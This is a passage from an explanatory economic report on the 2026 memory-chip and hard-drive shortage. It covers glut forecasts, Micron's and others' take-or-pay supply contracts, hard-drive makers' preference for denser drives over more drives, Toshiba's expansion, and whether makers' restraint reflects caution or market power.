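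Still, a manager who held back in January for fear that spending would weaken during the year was wrong. The fear about 2028 is harder to judge. All four companies planned to spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thought a combined $1 trillion likely. That would be an increase of at least $260 billion over 2026, and the increase alone would be more than four times their free cash flow in the year to September. They would need much higher earnings or a lot of borrowing, so the strong spending of 2026 made the financial worry more serious.

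### Would there be a glut in 2028?

Forecasters disagreed by many years about when the shortage would end. In the table, Daishin Securities' warning comes from Digital Today, and IDC's forecast comes from IDC (2026). The Adata chairman's forecast comes from *Adata boss predicts memory shortages and soaring DRAM prices will persist* (Udinmwen, 2026), and the forecast by Sigmaintell, a Beijing consultancy, comes from *Sigmaintell* (Chiang, 2026).

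| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Daishin Securities | Spring 2026 | Oversupply possible from 2027 if makers invest too much |
| IDC | June 2026 | Shortage beyond 2027 in key parts of the market |
| Chairman of Adata | July 2026 | Shortage for another decade, no AI bust before 2030 |
| Sigmaintell | September 2026 | Much smaller gap in 2027, possible downturn in 2029 |
| Micron | September 2026 | Tighter supply in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026 |
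| Counterpoint | October 2026 | DRAM and NAND prices could fall 20–30% in 2028 |

The warnings rest mainly on timing, since new supply could arrive as spending growth slows. Micron's first Idaho factory and SK Hynix's first factory at Yongin, South Korea, are due to start up in 2027, and Counterpoint expects expansions at Samsung and CXMT to take full effect in 2028. It thinks growth in the big technology companies' capital spending could slow to almost nothing that year. If it did, and memory's share of their budgets stayed the same, 25% more output would cut prices by about 20%, the lower end of Counterpoint's range.

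In July, Wang (2026) reported in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* that a rally in memory shares had stalled as investors reconsidered the risk of oversupply. Writing for Bloomberg Opinion, Bryant (2026) saw the makers' extraordinary profits as a danger in themselves in *Micron’s massive profits are a guarantee of trouble*. In September, Howell (2026) raised the risk of overcapacity as a question for US policy in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*.

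Micron's Sanjay Mehrotra disagreed most directly, telling investors in September that he could not see when supply would catch up. "In calendar 2027 as well as 2028, we see demand exceeding supply," he said, according to Slashdot's *Micron Projects Tightening RAM Shortages Through 2028 As It Generates Record Profit* (2026). He expected self-driving cars and humanoid robots to add a lot of demand by the end of the decade, with the most automated cars each carrying more than 200 gigabytes of memory. Those markets would help a factory opening in 2028 only if they grew before AI companies slowed down.

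Global Semi Research argued in April that the makers were spending too little. It thought this boom differed from earlier ones because of the nature of AI demand, the economics of modern memory production and the industry's greater discipline. But if all the makers followed this advice, they would give up the discipline that was supposed to keep them safe. Adata's chairman also has a commercial interest, because his company buys memory chips and resells them in modules, and it benefits when customers expect a long shortage.

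Counterpoint and Micron disagree about 2028. Counterpoint expects makers to move some output from servers back to phones, cars and other products, and prices to return toward normal as they do, but it doesn't call this a glut. The average DRAM price nearly quadrupled in the year to the third quarter of 2026. A 30% fall would leave it at about 2.7 times its earlier level, and a new factory could be very profitable at that price. Even a 70% fall, like the one that ended in early 2023, would leave it slightly higher than in the third quarter of 2025, when Micron was already profitable.

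## Why did the lack of long-term contracts matter?

In December 2025, Sandisk's chief executive, David Goeckeler, complained that customers committed to buying flash for only about three months at a time, while factories take years to build. Sandisk itself made a much longer commitment in January 2026, when it extended its joint venture with Kioxia at the Yokkaichi plant by five years, to the end of 2034. TrendForce reported that Sandisk would pay Kioxia $1.165 billion between 2026 and 2029 for manufacturing and guaranteed supply. If AI demand collapsed, Sandisk would still owe that money, but its customers could stop ordering within a quarter.

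### How memory was usually sold

A large buyer and a memory maker typically agreed on roughly how much memory the buyer would take over a year, then negotiated the price every quarter. Micron's older long-term agreements ran for a year at a time, according to 권 (2026), in *마이크론 CEO "2027년 물량 75% 판매"…엔비디아와 협력 지속*. The volumes were closer to forecasts than to obligations. A buyer could order less during a glut and wait for next quarter's lower price, and the maker could ship less than it had promised or ask for more money during a shortage. These agreements helped a maker plan the next quarter's production, but they gave it little assurance of sales from a factory that would open two and a half years later.

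Some chipmakers got firmer commitments during the pandemic, but suppliers renegotiated or postponed many of those contracts once the shortage became a surplus, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis summarized on the news site Wallstreetcn. Microchip Technology, which makes the small processors that control cars and appliances, started a program in 2021 that required long-term commitments from customers. It dropped the program a few years later, when supply exceeded demand. In November 2025 its chief executive, Steve Sanghi, said the company would not force customers to buy anything they didn't need.

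Suppliers have good reasons to give way when a customer wants to buy less than its contract requires. Suppose a customer has agreed to buy 100 chips a month but now needs only 60. If the supplier enforces the contract, the customer ends the year with 480 spare chips, enough for eight months. The customer will use those up before ordering again, so the supplier has mostly collected next year's revenue early. The supplier has also annoyed the customer, who may choose a more flexible rival next time.

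The lack of long-term contracts was partly the makers' own choice. Buyers were avoiding long commitments in January, but TrendForce described Samsung and SK Hynix as also hesitant to sign long-term deals while supply was tight. Based on the quarterly forecasts, contract prices for conventional DRAM roughly tripled between the end of 2025 and the spring of 2026. A maker that had fixed its price in December would have been selling at about a third of the market price by then.

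### What makes a contract bankable

A contract is bankable if a lender or a cautious board can count on the revenue from it when deciding whether to fund a factory. The contract has to fix the volume, or the customer could order no chips, however good the price. It also has to set a fixed or minimum price, or the customer could buy the full volume at a price that doesn't cover the factory's cost. A take-or-pay clause makes the customer pay for the agreed volume even if it doesn't take it. Penalties make it expensive for the customer to leave, and a cash deposit ensures that the maker already holds some of the money if there is a dispute.

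In the earlier example, a factory that cost $20 billion was worth $40 billion if AI demand lasted and $5 billion if it slumped. At even odds, the company was better off waiting a year. Suppose a long-term contract raises the factory's value in a slump to $18 billion.

| | Demand lasts | Demand slumps | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now without a contract | Gain $20 billion | Lose $15 billion | Gain $2.5 billion |
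| Build now with a contract | Gain $20 billion | Lose $2 billion | Gain $9 billion |
| Wait a year | Gain $12 billion | $0 | Gain $6 billion |

If p is again the probability that demand lasts, waiting still gains an average of 12p billion dollars, and building now with a contract gains

40p + 18(1 − p) − 20 = 22p − 2

With the contract, building now is better whenever p is above 20%, compared with about 65% without it. So even a manager who thought a slump more likely than not would build. If a slump comes, the contract shifts $13 billion of the loss from the maker to its customers, though it doesn't make a slump less likely.

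Customers will usually want a limit on the price in return for taking that risk. If the limit lowers the factory's value in good times from $40 billion to $36 billion, the maker still gains an average of $7 billion by building now. Waiting would be equally attractive if that value fell to $34 billion.

### What the makers signed in 2026

Sandisk had completed its first long-term agreement by the end of January. It didn't disclose the terms, but TrendForce reported that the customer would pay partly in advance and that Sandisk considered prepayment a key part of such deals. By late October, Sandisk had committed about half of its supply for fiscal 2027 and two-thirds for fiscal 2028 under long-term contracts, according to 鲍's news site.

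Samsung and SK Hynix had overcome their hesitation by the autumn. Han (2026), in *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals*, reported that AI and cloud companies were increasingly signing agreements of three to five years. The 70% in the title is an upper limit for the largest makers, so either Korean company may have committed much less. The protection the deals give also depends on their terms, which the two companies have mostly kept private.

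Micron has explained its contracts, which it calls Strategic Customer Agreements, in more detail. *MU Q3 2026 Earnings*, a transcript of its June call with investors, describes the first 16. All are take-or-pay contracts for specific volumes. Micron said the typical term is five years, to the end of 2030, but its automotive agreements generally run for three. The September figures come from 鲍.

| | June 2026 | September 2026 |
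|---|---|---|
| Agreements signed | 16 | 26 |
| Minimum contracted revenue | About $100 billion | About $150 billion |
| Deposits and other financial commitments from customers | $22 billion | $32 billion |
| Expected share of Micron's revenue over the term | About 25% | More than 35% |

The largest agreements generally set a maximum and a minimum price. For existing products, the maximum is the market price in the second quarter of 2026. Futurum Research explains that the price resets every quarter within these limits. Micron hasn't published the minimum, but it expects its gross margin at that price to be well above its peak in any earlier cycle. *How one chip stock reversed the global tech selloff* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts that earlier peak in the low 60% range.

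By a rough calculation, the market price could halve before the minimum price had any effect. Micron's gross margin was about 85% in the quarter to May, so a chip that cost $15 to make sold for $100. If the minimum price gives a margin of 70%, the same chip can't sell for less than $50. Even at that price, Micron would earn more on each chip than in any previous boom. Brian Chin, an analyst at Stifel, likewise said that the historical maximum had become the minimum.

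Micron gives up later price increases in exchange for this protection. If contract prices rose as forecast in the second half of 2026, a chip that sold for $100 in the spring would sell for about $130 by the end of the year, but a customer with a price limit would still pay $100. Lichtenberg reports that some investors complained about Micron capping its prices. By September the company was asking for higher prices in new agreements.

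The $150 billion is a minimum, which Micron calculates by multiplying the smallest volumes customers must buy by the lowest prices they can pay. S&P Global (2026) describes the corresponding June figure as contractually enforceable. About a quarter of the expected revenue under the agreements comes from sales without a set price. Customers will negotiate those prices periodically at market rates, so Micron is guaranteed the sales but not a particular amount of revenue from them.

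The $150 billion minimum comes to about $35 billion a year if spread evenly until the end of 2030. That is nearly as much as Micron's revenue in fiscal 2025, but only about 14% of its yearly revenue at the rate it forecast for the quarter to November 2026. It is also less than the $50 billion or more that Micron plans to spend on buildings and equipment in fiscal 2027. When Timothy Arcuri of UBS made a similar comparison in June, Mehrotra replied that he expected actual revenue to be much higher than the minimum. That is likely while memory is scarce, but a contract makes a factory a safer investment only if it helps in a slump.

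The deposits also gave Micron cash to build with. About $18 billion of the $22 billion that customers had committed by June was cash, and the rest was letters of credit, which are banks' promises to pay. Micron expected to receive about $10 billion of the cash in the quarter to September. Mark Murphy, the chief financial officer, said Micron could use the cash without restrictions. Micron has to return the cash to customers, mostly in the second half of each agreement.

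### Did the contracts change what makers spent?

Micron announced its first big spending increases, for fiscal 2026 and 2027, in March 2026, before it had signed most of its contracts. At the end of May, its agreements with set prices guaranteed only a little over $5 billion. On June 24, it announced $100 billion in agreements, nearly all of which it had signed in the previous four weeks.

Micron's March plans implied spending of at least $35 billion in fiscal 2027. In June it expected to spend more than about $10 billion a quarter that year, or over $40 billion in total, and by September its plan implied $50 billion or more. If Micron ends up spending $50 billion, it was willing to announce about 70% of that before it signed the large contracts, though it was probably negotiating some of them in March and may have been counting on them.

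Micron's executives connected the contracts with investment. In June Murphy described them as "committed volume that we can be confident about making our investments", and in September he gave them as a reason for the fiscal 2027 increase in investment. Mehrotra made a weaker connection in a published statement that month, quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Micron CEO bets fiscal 2027 tops a record 2026, raises capital spending* (2026). He mentioned higher investment and the agreements in the same sentence, but credited the agreements with making Micron's financial results more durable.

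The executives' explanation is plausible for the buildings that Micron added to its plans after June, which will produce memory in 2028 or later. But rising demand, rising prices and far more cash would have encouraged Micron to spend more that summer even without contracts. The executives also have a reason to emphasize contracts, because shareholders worried in March about higher spending, and guaranteed sales make that spending look less risky.

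Sandisk got the commitments Goeckeler had wanted and still gave priority to its shareholders. In one quarter of 2026, it spent about eight times as much on buybacks as on capex. In October, with two-thirds of its fiscal 2028 supply under contract, it promised to return all its surplus cash to shareholders. Sandisk could still expand under that promise, but its customers' short commitments can't have been its only reason for holding back.

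The lack of a long-term contract probably mattered most to a maker that was already close to building. In the factory example, a contract changes the decision only when p is between 20% and about 65%. A more optimistic maker would build anyway, as Micron largely seems to have done in March, and a more pessimistic one would wait even with a contract.

### Would customers pay in a slump?

A maker doesn't have to be certain that its customers will pay. If q is the probability that they honor the contract in a slump, the example factory's average value in a slump, in billions of dollars, is

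5 + 13q

If a slump is as likely as not, building now is better than waiting when this value is above 12, which requires q to be above about 54%. Microchip's experience suggests that this can't safely be assumed for an ordinary long-term contract, so a lot depends on whether Micron's stronger terms hold.

권 reports that at a conference in Austin, Texas, on November 18, an interviewer asked Mehrotra what would happen if demand for AI chips fell by 10% to 15% in 2029 and customers threatened to take their future business elsewhere unless Micron released them from their agreements. Mehrotra said that customers' executives and purchasing teams had discussed the agreements thoroughly before signing, and that he didn't think they could get out of them. He may be right legally, but the suppliers that gave way after the pandemic did so to keep their customers, and Micron will want to keep the world's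 largest memory buyers.

Its deposits would make it harder for customers to leave. The $32 billion of financial commitments is about 21% of the $150 billion minimum. If the market price falls 10% below the minimum price, a customer that leaves saves 10% on its remaining purchases but could lose a deposit worth about twice as much. If the market price falls 30% below the minimum, leaving is cheaper, unless a court makes the customer pay the rest.

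This assumes that a customer that cancels forfeits its deposit. Lichtenberg reports that it does, but Murphy was vaguer on the June call. When Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley asked what would happen to the cash if customers canceled, Murphy called it a separate commitment that reflected a binding agreement.

The deposits and guarantees should protect Micron most around 2028, because each delivery reduces what customers still have to buy, while Micron keeps most of the deposits until the second half of the contracts. If Micron delivers at an even pace and has returned nothing by late 2028, the current deposits and guarantees will equal about 43% of the remaining purchases. The protection will then weaken as Micron returns the deposits.

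A moderate fall in prices would give customers little reason to leave their contracts. If the chip that sold for $100 in the spring of 2026 and about $130 by the end of the year then fell in price by 30%, the most that Counterpoint expects for 2028, it would sell for $91. A customer with a $50 minimum would pay that market price and would gain no discount by leaving. But a 70% fall, like the one that ended in early 2023, would take the price to $39, or 22% below the minimum. The customer would then save about as much by leaving as it would lose in deposits at today's ratio.

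Customers might also want to leave a contract because they no longer needed the memory. They could resell standard DRAM at the market price, but HBM designed for a particular processor would be much harder to resell. A company that had run out of money might stop paying, however much it stood to lose by doing so.

Most of the guaranteed revenue depends on a few buyers. Nine of Micron's first 16 agreements were with small automotive customers, but the four very large customers and three medium-sized ones probably account for most of the $100 billion. Lichtenberg identifies the four as hyperscalers. Micron said only that its large customers included data-center companies, and Mehrotra gave no number when an analyst asked. In October Sandisk said that 95% of its long-term contract partners had investment-grade credit ratings, so they should be able to pay in a slump, but they may not be willing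 to.

Many of these buyers also rely on one another. Cloud companies invest in AI developers, which then commit to buying the cloud companies' computing power. Oracle, which has a very large contract with OpenAI, had $638 billion of undelivered orders in mid-2026, according to the Journal analysis. If OpenAI couldn't pay Oracle, Oracle might not be able to pay its own suppliers. The Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, has warned that a cut in data-center spending would reduce revenue throughout this supply chain at the same time (Fortune, 2026). Contracts with five AI companies protect a memory maker if one changes its plans, but much less if all five are in trouble.

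Contracts can also encourage the overbuilding that makers fear. BIS's *Progress and peril* (2026) warns that shortages may worsen over-investment, because companies sign long contracts to secure future capacity and become more exposed if demand is lower than expected. If every memory maker has contracts that justify a new factory, they may all build one.

The part of the market without contracts would then suffer more in a slump. Long-term agreements now cover about half of all DRAM purchases. If total purchases fell by 10% and customers kept taking everything they had contracted for, purchases in the other half would fall by 20%. Prices there would drop further than they would have without the contracts, giving contracted customers more reason to leave their contracts. In *Micron's memory boom*, Vellante (2026) assumes that a lasting change in the memory business and a strong cycle can coexist.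 Take-or-pay contracts could be an example, since they protect a maker's contracted sales while making prices for its other sales less stable.

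## Why did hard-drive makers choose bigger drives over more drives?

By October 2026, Seagate had promised customers most of its nearline output through 2028, and expanding drive production would have cost far less than building a memory factory. Yet Seagate and Western Digital planned to store more data on each drive rather than make more drives. Only Toshiba, the smallest of the three makers, announced a large expansion.

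### An industry that expected to shrink

Money limited drive makers much less than it limited chipmakers. Seagate spent 5% of its revenue on capex in the quarter to October 2, 2026, while Micron spent 20% in its latest quarter. Drive makers need cleanrooms and chipmaking tools to produce the tiny heads that read and write data, but much of the remaining work is assembly and testing. They buy motors and electronics from other companies.

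Hard-drive makers had less reason than chipmakers to expect their sales to grow. Worldwide sales peaked at about 650 million drives in 2010 and had fallen by more than three quarters by 2023, mainly because PCs switched to flash. *Toshiba to Expand HDD Production* (Shilov, 2019) described unit sales as still declining even though data centers wanted more high-capacity drives. According to Lockwood, the makers expected flash to keep taking their business and chose not to reinvest in production capacity. CDRinfo had already reported in late 2015 that Toshiba planned to scale down its drive division gradually and might lay off workers at its Philippine factory.

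The 2023 slump made expansion look even less attractive. Seagate's revenue fell by more than a third that fiscal year, to $7.4 billion, as cloud companies used up drives they had already bought. The company lost $529 million. More than half of that came from a $300 million US penalty for selling drives to Huawei, but Seagate was also paying for factories it couldn't keep busy.

The long decline had also removed most of the competition. Seagate bought Samsung's drive business in 2011 and Western Digital bought Hitachi's in 2012. 快科技's *第三大HDD硬盘厂商东芝宣布扩产* (2026) puts Seagate's market share at 47%, Western Digital's at 42% and Toshiba's at 11%.

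### How a disk holds more data

Hard-drive makers can ship more storage without making more drives by raising areal density, the amount of data stored per unit area of a disk. A drive with ten 4-terabyte disks holds 40 terabytes. With 5-terabyte disks it holds 50, or 25% more, using the same number of disks, heads and motors. A maker that ships a million of these drives a quarter would go from shipping 40 exabytes to 50 (an exabyte is a million terabytes).

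If a 40-terabyte drive and a 50-terabyte drive each cost $300 to make, the cost per terabyte falls from $7.50 to $6 with the larger drive. The customer saves too, because storing an exabyte takes 20,000 drives instead of 25,000, and each drive needs a slot, power and a share of a server.

Raising the density is difficult. A disk's magnetic coating consists of tiny grains, and the head records a bit by magnetizing a small patch of them in one direction. To fit more bits on the disk, the maker has to shrink the patches and the grains. If the grains are too small, ordinary warmth can flip their magnetization and destroy the data. An alloy that holds its magnetization more firmly prevents this, but the head's magnetic field is then too weak to write on it.

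Heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) gets around this with a laser in the head. The laser heats a spot on the disk to several hundred degrees for about a nanosecond, which makes the alloy easier to magnetize. The head writes the bit, and the spot cools almost at once, fixing the bit in place.

Seagate's newest HAMR drives, sold as Mozaic 4, hold up to 44 terabytes, and Seagate was increasing shipments to two cloud companies in October, according to 鲍. Western Digital was still relying on an older method, ePMR, which runs an extra current through the head to write more precisely. Its newest ePMR drives hold up to 40 terabytes, and 鲍 reports that it planned to start volume shipments of HAMR drives in the first half of 2027. It also planned a later model with eleven disks of 5 terabytes each. An eleventh disk requires more parts, and Seagate decided to stay with ten to avoid the cost and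 mechanical complexity.

Both companies can fit in still more data by overlapping the tracks on a disk like roof shingles, but changing one track then means rewriting its neighbors, so customers have to adapt their software. More than half of Western Digital's nearline shipments already used this method in January, according to StatementDog's *威騰電子 (WDC) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*.

### Can density supply 25% growth every year?

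In October, Seagate's managers said that capital spending of 4% to 6% of revenue was enough to increase the nearline storage it ships by about 25% a year. Going from 4 to 5 terabytes per disk provides one year of that growth. The next terabyte adds only 20% and the one after that 17%, so each increase has to be larger than the last to sustain 25%. Starting at 4 terabytes, a disk would have to hold 7.8 after three years. Seagate has demonstrated 8 terabytes per disk in its laboratory, but its next drive holds a little over 50 terabytes in total, and the company expected to start sending it to customers only by the end of 2027.

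The total storage that makers ship can grow for a while without further gains in maximum density, because many of the drives they sell are older models. Suppose 20% of a maker's drives hold 44 terabytes and the rest hold 28. If the larger model's share rises to 70%, the average capacity goes from 31.2 to 39.2 terabytes, an increase of 26%. Seagate had plenty of room for this kind of growth. It expected HAMR drives to provide about half of its nearline storage by the end of 2026, and Mozaic 4 only about a quarter.

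Western Digital's results partly support Seagate's claim. In October 2025 Western Digital said it would not add capacity to make more drives, and its capital spending that quarter was $73 million, or 2.6% of revenue, according to StatementDog's *威騰電子 (WDC) 2026 Q1 法說會逐字稿*. A year later it shipped 22% more storage. Some of that growth may have come from running existing production lines harder, which a company can't repeat every year.

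Higher-density HAMR drives take longer to make, though, so Seagate has to buy additional tools just to keep its output of drives steady. Micron has a similar problem with its newer chip processes.

### What the two companies earned and spent

The January forecast that Seagate's capital intensity would stay near 4% was only slightly too low, but revenue had grown so much that a similar percentage meant much more spending. Quarterly capex doubled from $105 million to $211 million in a year, according to 鲍 in *希捷科技Q1财季营收同比增长61%，自由现金流、毛利率齐创纪录新高*. The table also uses figures from 杨 (2026), in *希捷科技发布2027财年第一财季财务业绩*, and Western Digital (2025).

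| September quarter of 2026 | Seagate | Western Digital |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.23 billion | $4.38 billion |
| Revenue growth in a year | 61% | 55% |
| Gross margin | 57.8% | 58.1% |
| Gross margin a year earlier | 40.1% | 43.9% |
| Data shipped | 220 exabytes | 248 exabytes |
| Capex as a share of revenue | 5.0% | At least 5.0% |
| Revenue forecast for the next quarter | $4.8 billion | $5.1 billion |

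Western Digital moved further from its earlier policy. In January it said capex would stay at 4% to 6% of revenue. In October its chief financial officer, Kris Sennesael, said capex would be slightly above that range for the next two years but would average within it over five. 鲍 reports in *西部数据CFO驳斥AI需求见顶论* that capex had already more than tripled from the year before. If "slightly above" means 7%, the company would soon be spending about $360 million a quarter, nearly five times as much as in autumn 2025.

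Sennesael said the money would go into heads, disks and factory automation and would not increase the number of drives. Outsiders can't easily check that from the capital spending figures, because equipment that makes better heads and disks could also make more of them. Investors didn't welcome the spending. The shares fell about 3% the day after the results, even though the profit forecast was well above analysts' estimates.

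Higher prices explain most of both companies' recent gain in profit, even though both put density at the center of their strategy. Dividing Western Digital's revenue by the data it shipped gives an average price of about $17.70 per terabyte, up from $13.90 a year earlier. Its cost per terabyte, calculated the same way, fell only from about $7.80 to $7.40, so roughly nine tenths of the increase in gross profit per terabyte came from price. Seagate's costs were falling more slowly than before because the parts it buys from other companies had become more expensive. Its chief financial officer, Gianluca Romano, said Seagate was passing those increases on to customers as contracts came up for renewal.

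Seagate had other uses for its cash. Its free cash flow for the quarter was $1.48 billion, seven times its capex, and it repaid $1.2 billion of debt. It planned to increase share buybacks from the March quarter of 2027 and aimed to eventually return 75% of free cash flow to shareholders.

### Did bigger drives meet demand?

Western Digital's price rises are strong evidence that denser drives did not add storage as fast as customers wanted it. If they had, the price per terabyte should have fallen along with the cost. In January, Western Digital described the price as rising only slightly, but by the September quarter it was 28% higher than a year earlier. Combined with 22% growth in shipments, that implies a 56% increase in revenue, almost exactly what the company reported.

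Seagate must have seen something similar. If the storage capacity it shipped had grown by 25%, its average price per terabyte would have had to rise by about 29% for revenue to grow by 61%.

The order books grew longer during the year, too. The early 2026 commitments below come from Constellation Research.

| | Early 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Seagate | All nearline output for 2026 allocated | Most nearline output allocated through 2028, with some agreements to 2030 |
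| Western Digital | Firm orders from its seven largest customers through 2026, and agreements with three of its top five to 2027 or 2028 | "Visibility" of the top seven customers' demand to 2030 or 2031 |

Some of these commitments are firmer than others. Seagate's contracts set prices and drive models for 2027, but the company had not yet settled either for the 2028 output it had allocated. Western Digital's "visibility" may mean little more than customers sharing their plans. Some customers may also have reserved more than they needed, as memory buyers did. The order books therefore show that buyers were worried about supply, but they are a poor measure of how far demand exceeded it.

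Even so, the managers described demand they couldn't meet. Dave Mosley, Seagate's chief executive, said customers had already reserved anything the company could make beyond its plan. Sennesael suggested a slowdown in AI might help Western Digital make up its existing shortfall.

Supply growth of 25% a year might be enough in the long run. IDC, a market research firm, expects the amount of data generated worldwide to quadruple between 2024 and 2030, or grow 26% a year. It also expects about 60% of the data to be stored on hard drives. That can only mean the small part that people keep, because IDC expects the world to generate 718 zettabytes in 2030, and Seagate and Western Digital together were shipping less than 2 zettabytes a year. But if supply and demand both grow by about a quarter each year, an existing shortage won't close.

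Western Digital wasn't quite reaching that rate. Hsiao (2026), in *WD points to HAMR ramp and long-term contracts as pricing power builds*, reported in August that the company's shipment growth had slowed from the previous quarter. In October its chief executive, Irving Tan, called the September quarter the low point for shipment growth and said he expected growth to speed up during the rest of the fiscal year.

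### Flash was a very expensive alternative

Microsoft and Meta were among the cloud companies that turned to SSDs when hard drives ran short, according to Lockwood. They used a cheaper kind of flash that stores four bits in each cell.

By autumn 2026, SSDs cost about 20 times as much as hard drives for the same capacity, according to Nikkei figures in Evertiq's *Toshiba to double HDD capacity for AI data centres* (2026). At Western Digital's average price, an exabyte of hard drives costs about $18 million, so an exabyte of SSDs would cost around $350 million. A company that moved 5% of its data from hard drives to SSDs at those prices would nearly double what it paid for storage.

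The price gap between flash and hard drives had widened during the shortage. TrendForce's quarterly forecasts imply that flash contract prices roughly tripled over the first three quarters of 2026, while Western Digital's price per terabyte rose by 28% over a full year. If SSD prices followed the forecasts, flash had been at most about nine times as expensive as hard drives a year earlier.

SSDs are faster and use less space, so some customers will choose them even at a much higher price. For bulk storage, however, the flash shortage pushed buyers back toward hard drives, which were also scarce. It also meant Seagate and Western Digital could raise prices a lot before customers would switch to SSDs. Even if flash prices fell by half, far more than TrendForce expected for early 2027, hard drives would still cost only a tenth as much.

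### Toshiba expands

Toshiba took a different course in October 2026. Nikkei reported that it would spend about 60 billion yen ($380 million) on its factory in the Philippines, its first major investment in hard drives for about five years. It aimed to double its production capacity for data-center drives in fiscal 2027, which ends in March 2028, and to raise its market share from just over 10% to 30% in the medium term. In February, its market-share target had been 20%, according to M Report's *Toshiba to Mass-Produce 40TB HAMR HDDs Starting in 2028* (2026).

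Toshiba planned to make both more drives and bigger ones. In a statement quoted in 财联社's *东芝宣布大举扩产HDD 希捷、西数股价重挫* (2026), the company promised to double the amount of storage it could make each year compared with fiscal 2025. New models would hold up to 40% more than old ones. If every drive held 40% more, Toshiba would need to make only 43% more drives to reach its goal. It also planned to automate inspection and cleanroom work, which should cut the extra staff it needed by about 40%.

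Investors reacted sharply on October 2, when Seagate's shares closed down 10.21% and Western Digital's fell 10%, according to Insider Monkey's *Toshiba Is Doubling Hard Drive Output*. Reports from earlier in the day differ because prices were still moving. *Seagate Tumbles 10%, Western Digital Drops 7%* (Moadel, 2026) gives Western Digital's fall that morning, and 财联社 recorded falls of as much as 16% at Seagate and 14% at Western Digital. A fund that tracks memory companies rose slightly that morning even though it owned shares in both, so investors don't seem to have been worried about memory in general.

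Based on the share counts in their latest results, the two companies together lost roughly $40 billion of market value, about 100 times what Toshiba planned to spend.

The expansion would add little to the world's supply. Suppose Toshiba starts with 11% of the market and its two rivals increase their shipments by 25% a year.

| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Seagate and Western Digital | 89 | 139 |
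| Toshiba | 11 | 22 |
| Toshiba's share | 11% | 14% |

Toshiba would have grown to 17 units just by keeping pace with its rivals, so the expansion adds about 5 units to a market of 156, or 3%. With the elasticity of −0.25 used earlier for memory, the extra supply would lower prices by about 11%. To reach a 30% share by then, Toshiba would have to grow more than fivefold.

Toshiba's record also suggests that doubling capacity won't be enough to gain much market share. In 2022 it planned to roughly double its nearline capacity between fiscal 2020 and fiscal 2025, according to China Daily's *Toshiba to kick off production for data center hard drives in China* (2022). At the end of that period it had only about a tenth of the market, down from nearly a fifth in 2015. So the loss of $40 billion makes more sense if investors were worried about what might follow, such as Toshiba expanding further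 or Seagate or Western Digital deciding to defend their market share. As a small maker, Toshiba also has less to lose than either of them if prices fall.

Mosley dismissed the threat on Seagate's October 27 earnings call. He said meaningful new capacity takes a great deal of research and technology investment, and that anyone who thought it meant plugging in a few machines was underestimating the difficulty by orders of magnitude. Tan argued that a rival unable to make its own heads and disks might have to produce more drives just to keep its market share. Toshiba buys many of these parts from other companies, so its suppliers would have to expand too.

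Both executives had an interest in reassuring shareholders, but they were right that Toshiba was behind in density. In April Toshiba began sending customers samples of 30-to-34-terabyte drives, and it didn't expect to mass-produce HAMR drives until the second half of fiscal 2028. Mosley's argument is weaker as an answer to the shortage, because Toshiba doesn't need to match a 44-terabyte drive to sell a 34-terabyte one to a customer who can't get enough of either. Toshiba also expected to double its capacity within about 18 months for less than Seagate spends on capex in two quarters.

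Seagate's shares kept falling after the Toshiba announcement. They closed at $667.85 on October 27, down 21% from their October 2 close but still up nearly 150% for the year. They fell by as much as another 8% in after-hours trading that day, despite record results.

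## Was the restraint caution or the use of market power?

On November 14, 2026, a federal judge in California let a group of consumers and small businesses proceed with a lawsuit accusing Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron of conspiring to keep DRAM scarce. Such an agreement would be illegal, but makers can also limit supply legally. Each may hold back because it can't tell whether demand will last until a new factory opens, or because it has independently concluded that extra output would lower the price of everything else it sells.

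### Why a large maker can lose by selling more

A simple formula gives the revenue that a maker gains or loses by selling one more unit of memory while its rivals keep their output fixed:

extra revenue = price × (1 − market share ÷ elasticity)

Here elasticity means the absolute value of the demand elasticity, which was 0.25 in the earlier example of a glut. At that value, if a maker with a third of the market sells another $100 of memory, the price falls enough that it loses about $133 on the rest of its sales, so its revenue falls by about $33. A maker with a tenth of the market loses only $40, so its revenue rises by $60. Samsung's share is well above the break-even point of 25%, so it could decide not to expand without speaking to SK Hynix, even if it was sure AI demand would last.

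The result depends heavily on the elasticity. The table applies the formula to the makers' shares of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

| Extra revenue from another $100 of DRAM | Market share | Elasticity 0.25 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 37.8% | −$51 | $24 | $62 |
| SK Hynix | 28.7% | −$15 | $43 | $71 |
| Micron | 20.6% | $18 | $59 | $79 |
| CXMT | About 9% | $64 | $82 | $91 |

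At a demand elasticity of 0.25, Samsung would have made more money by switching off some of its machines. There is little sign that it did, since total DRAM shipments were growing in 2026. Either buyers respond to prices more than the example assumes, or Samsung has goals beyond this year's revenue, such as keeping its customers.

A factory lasts for years, so buyers have time to redesign their products as memory prices change. If the elasticity over that period is 1, every maker in the table gains revenue by expanding. In the spring of 2026, Micron spent about $15 to make memory that it sold for $100. Even if memory from a new factory cost twice as much to make, Samsung would gain $62 in revenue from memory that cost it $30. Market power alone therefore can't explain a decision not to build if Samsung expected 2026 prices to last.

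If Samsung expected prices to fall, that can help explain why it held back. Suppose that memory selling for $100 in 2026 will sell for $40 when a new factory opens, and that it costs $30 to make there. If the elasticity of demand is 1, each extra unit would add about $25 to Samsung's revenue, $29 to SK Hynix's, $32 to Micron's and $36 to CXMT's. Samsung and SK Hynix would lose money by building, Micron would profit slightly and CXMT would profit more. Fear of a glut is therefore a stronger reason for a large maker to hold back than for a small one, and outsiders can't easily separate a large maker's caution from its market power.

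The formula also assumes that rivals don't react. If they would make up half of whatever Samsung held back, Samsung would gain $24 by selling another $100 even at an elasticity of 0.25, so restraint wouldn't be profitable. If rivals would instead together match any expansion, restraint would be profitable even for a smaller maker such as Micron, which would lose about $65 by selling another $100.

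Micron's stated policy of maintaining its share of the bits shipped gave Samsung and SK Hynix reason to expect that kind of response.

### Parallel decisions and agreements

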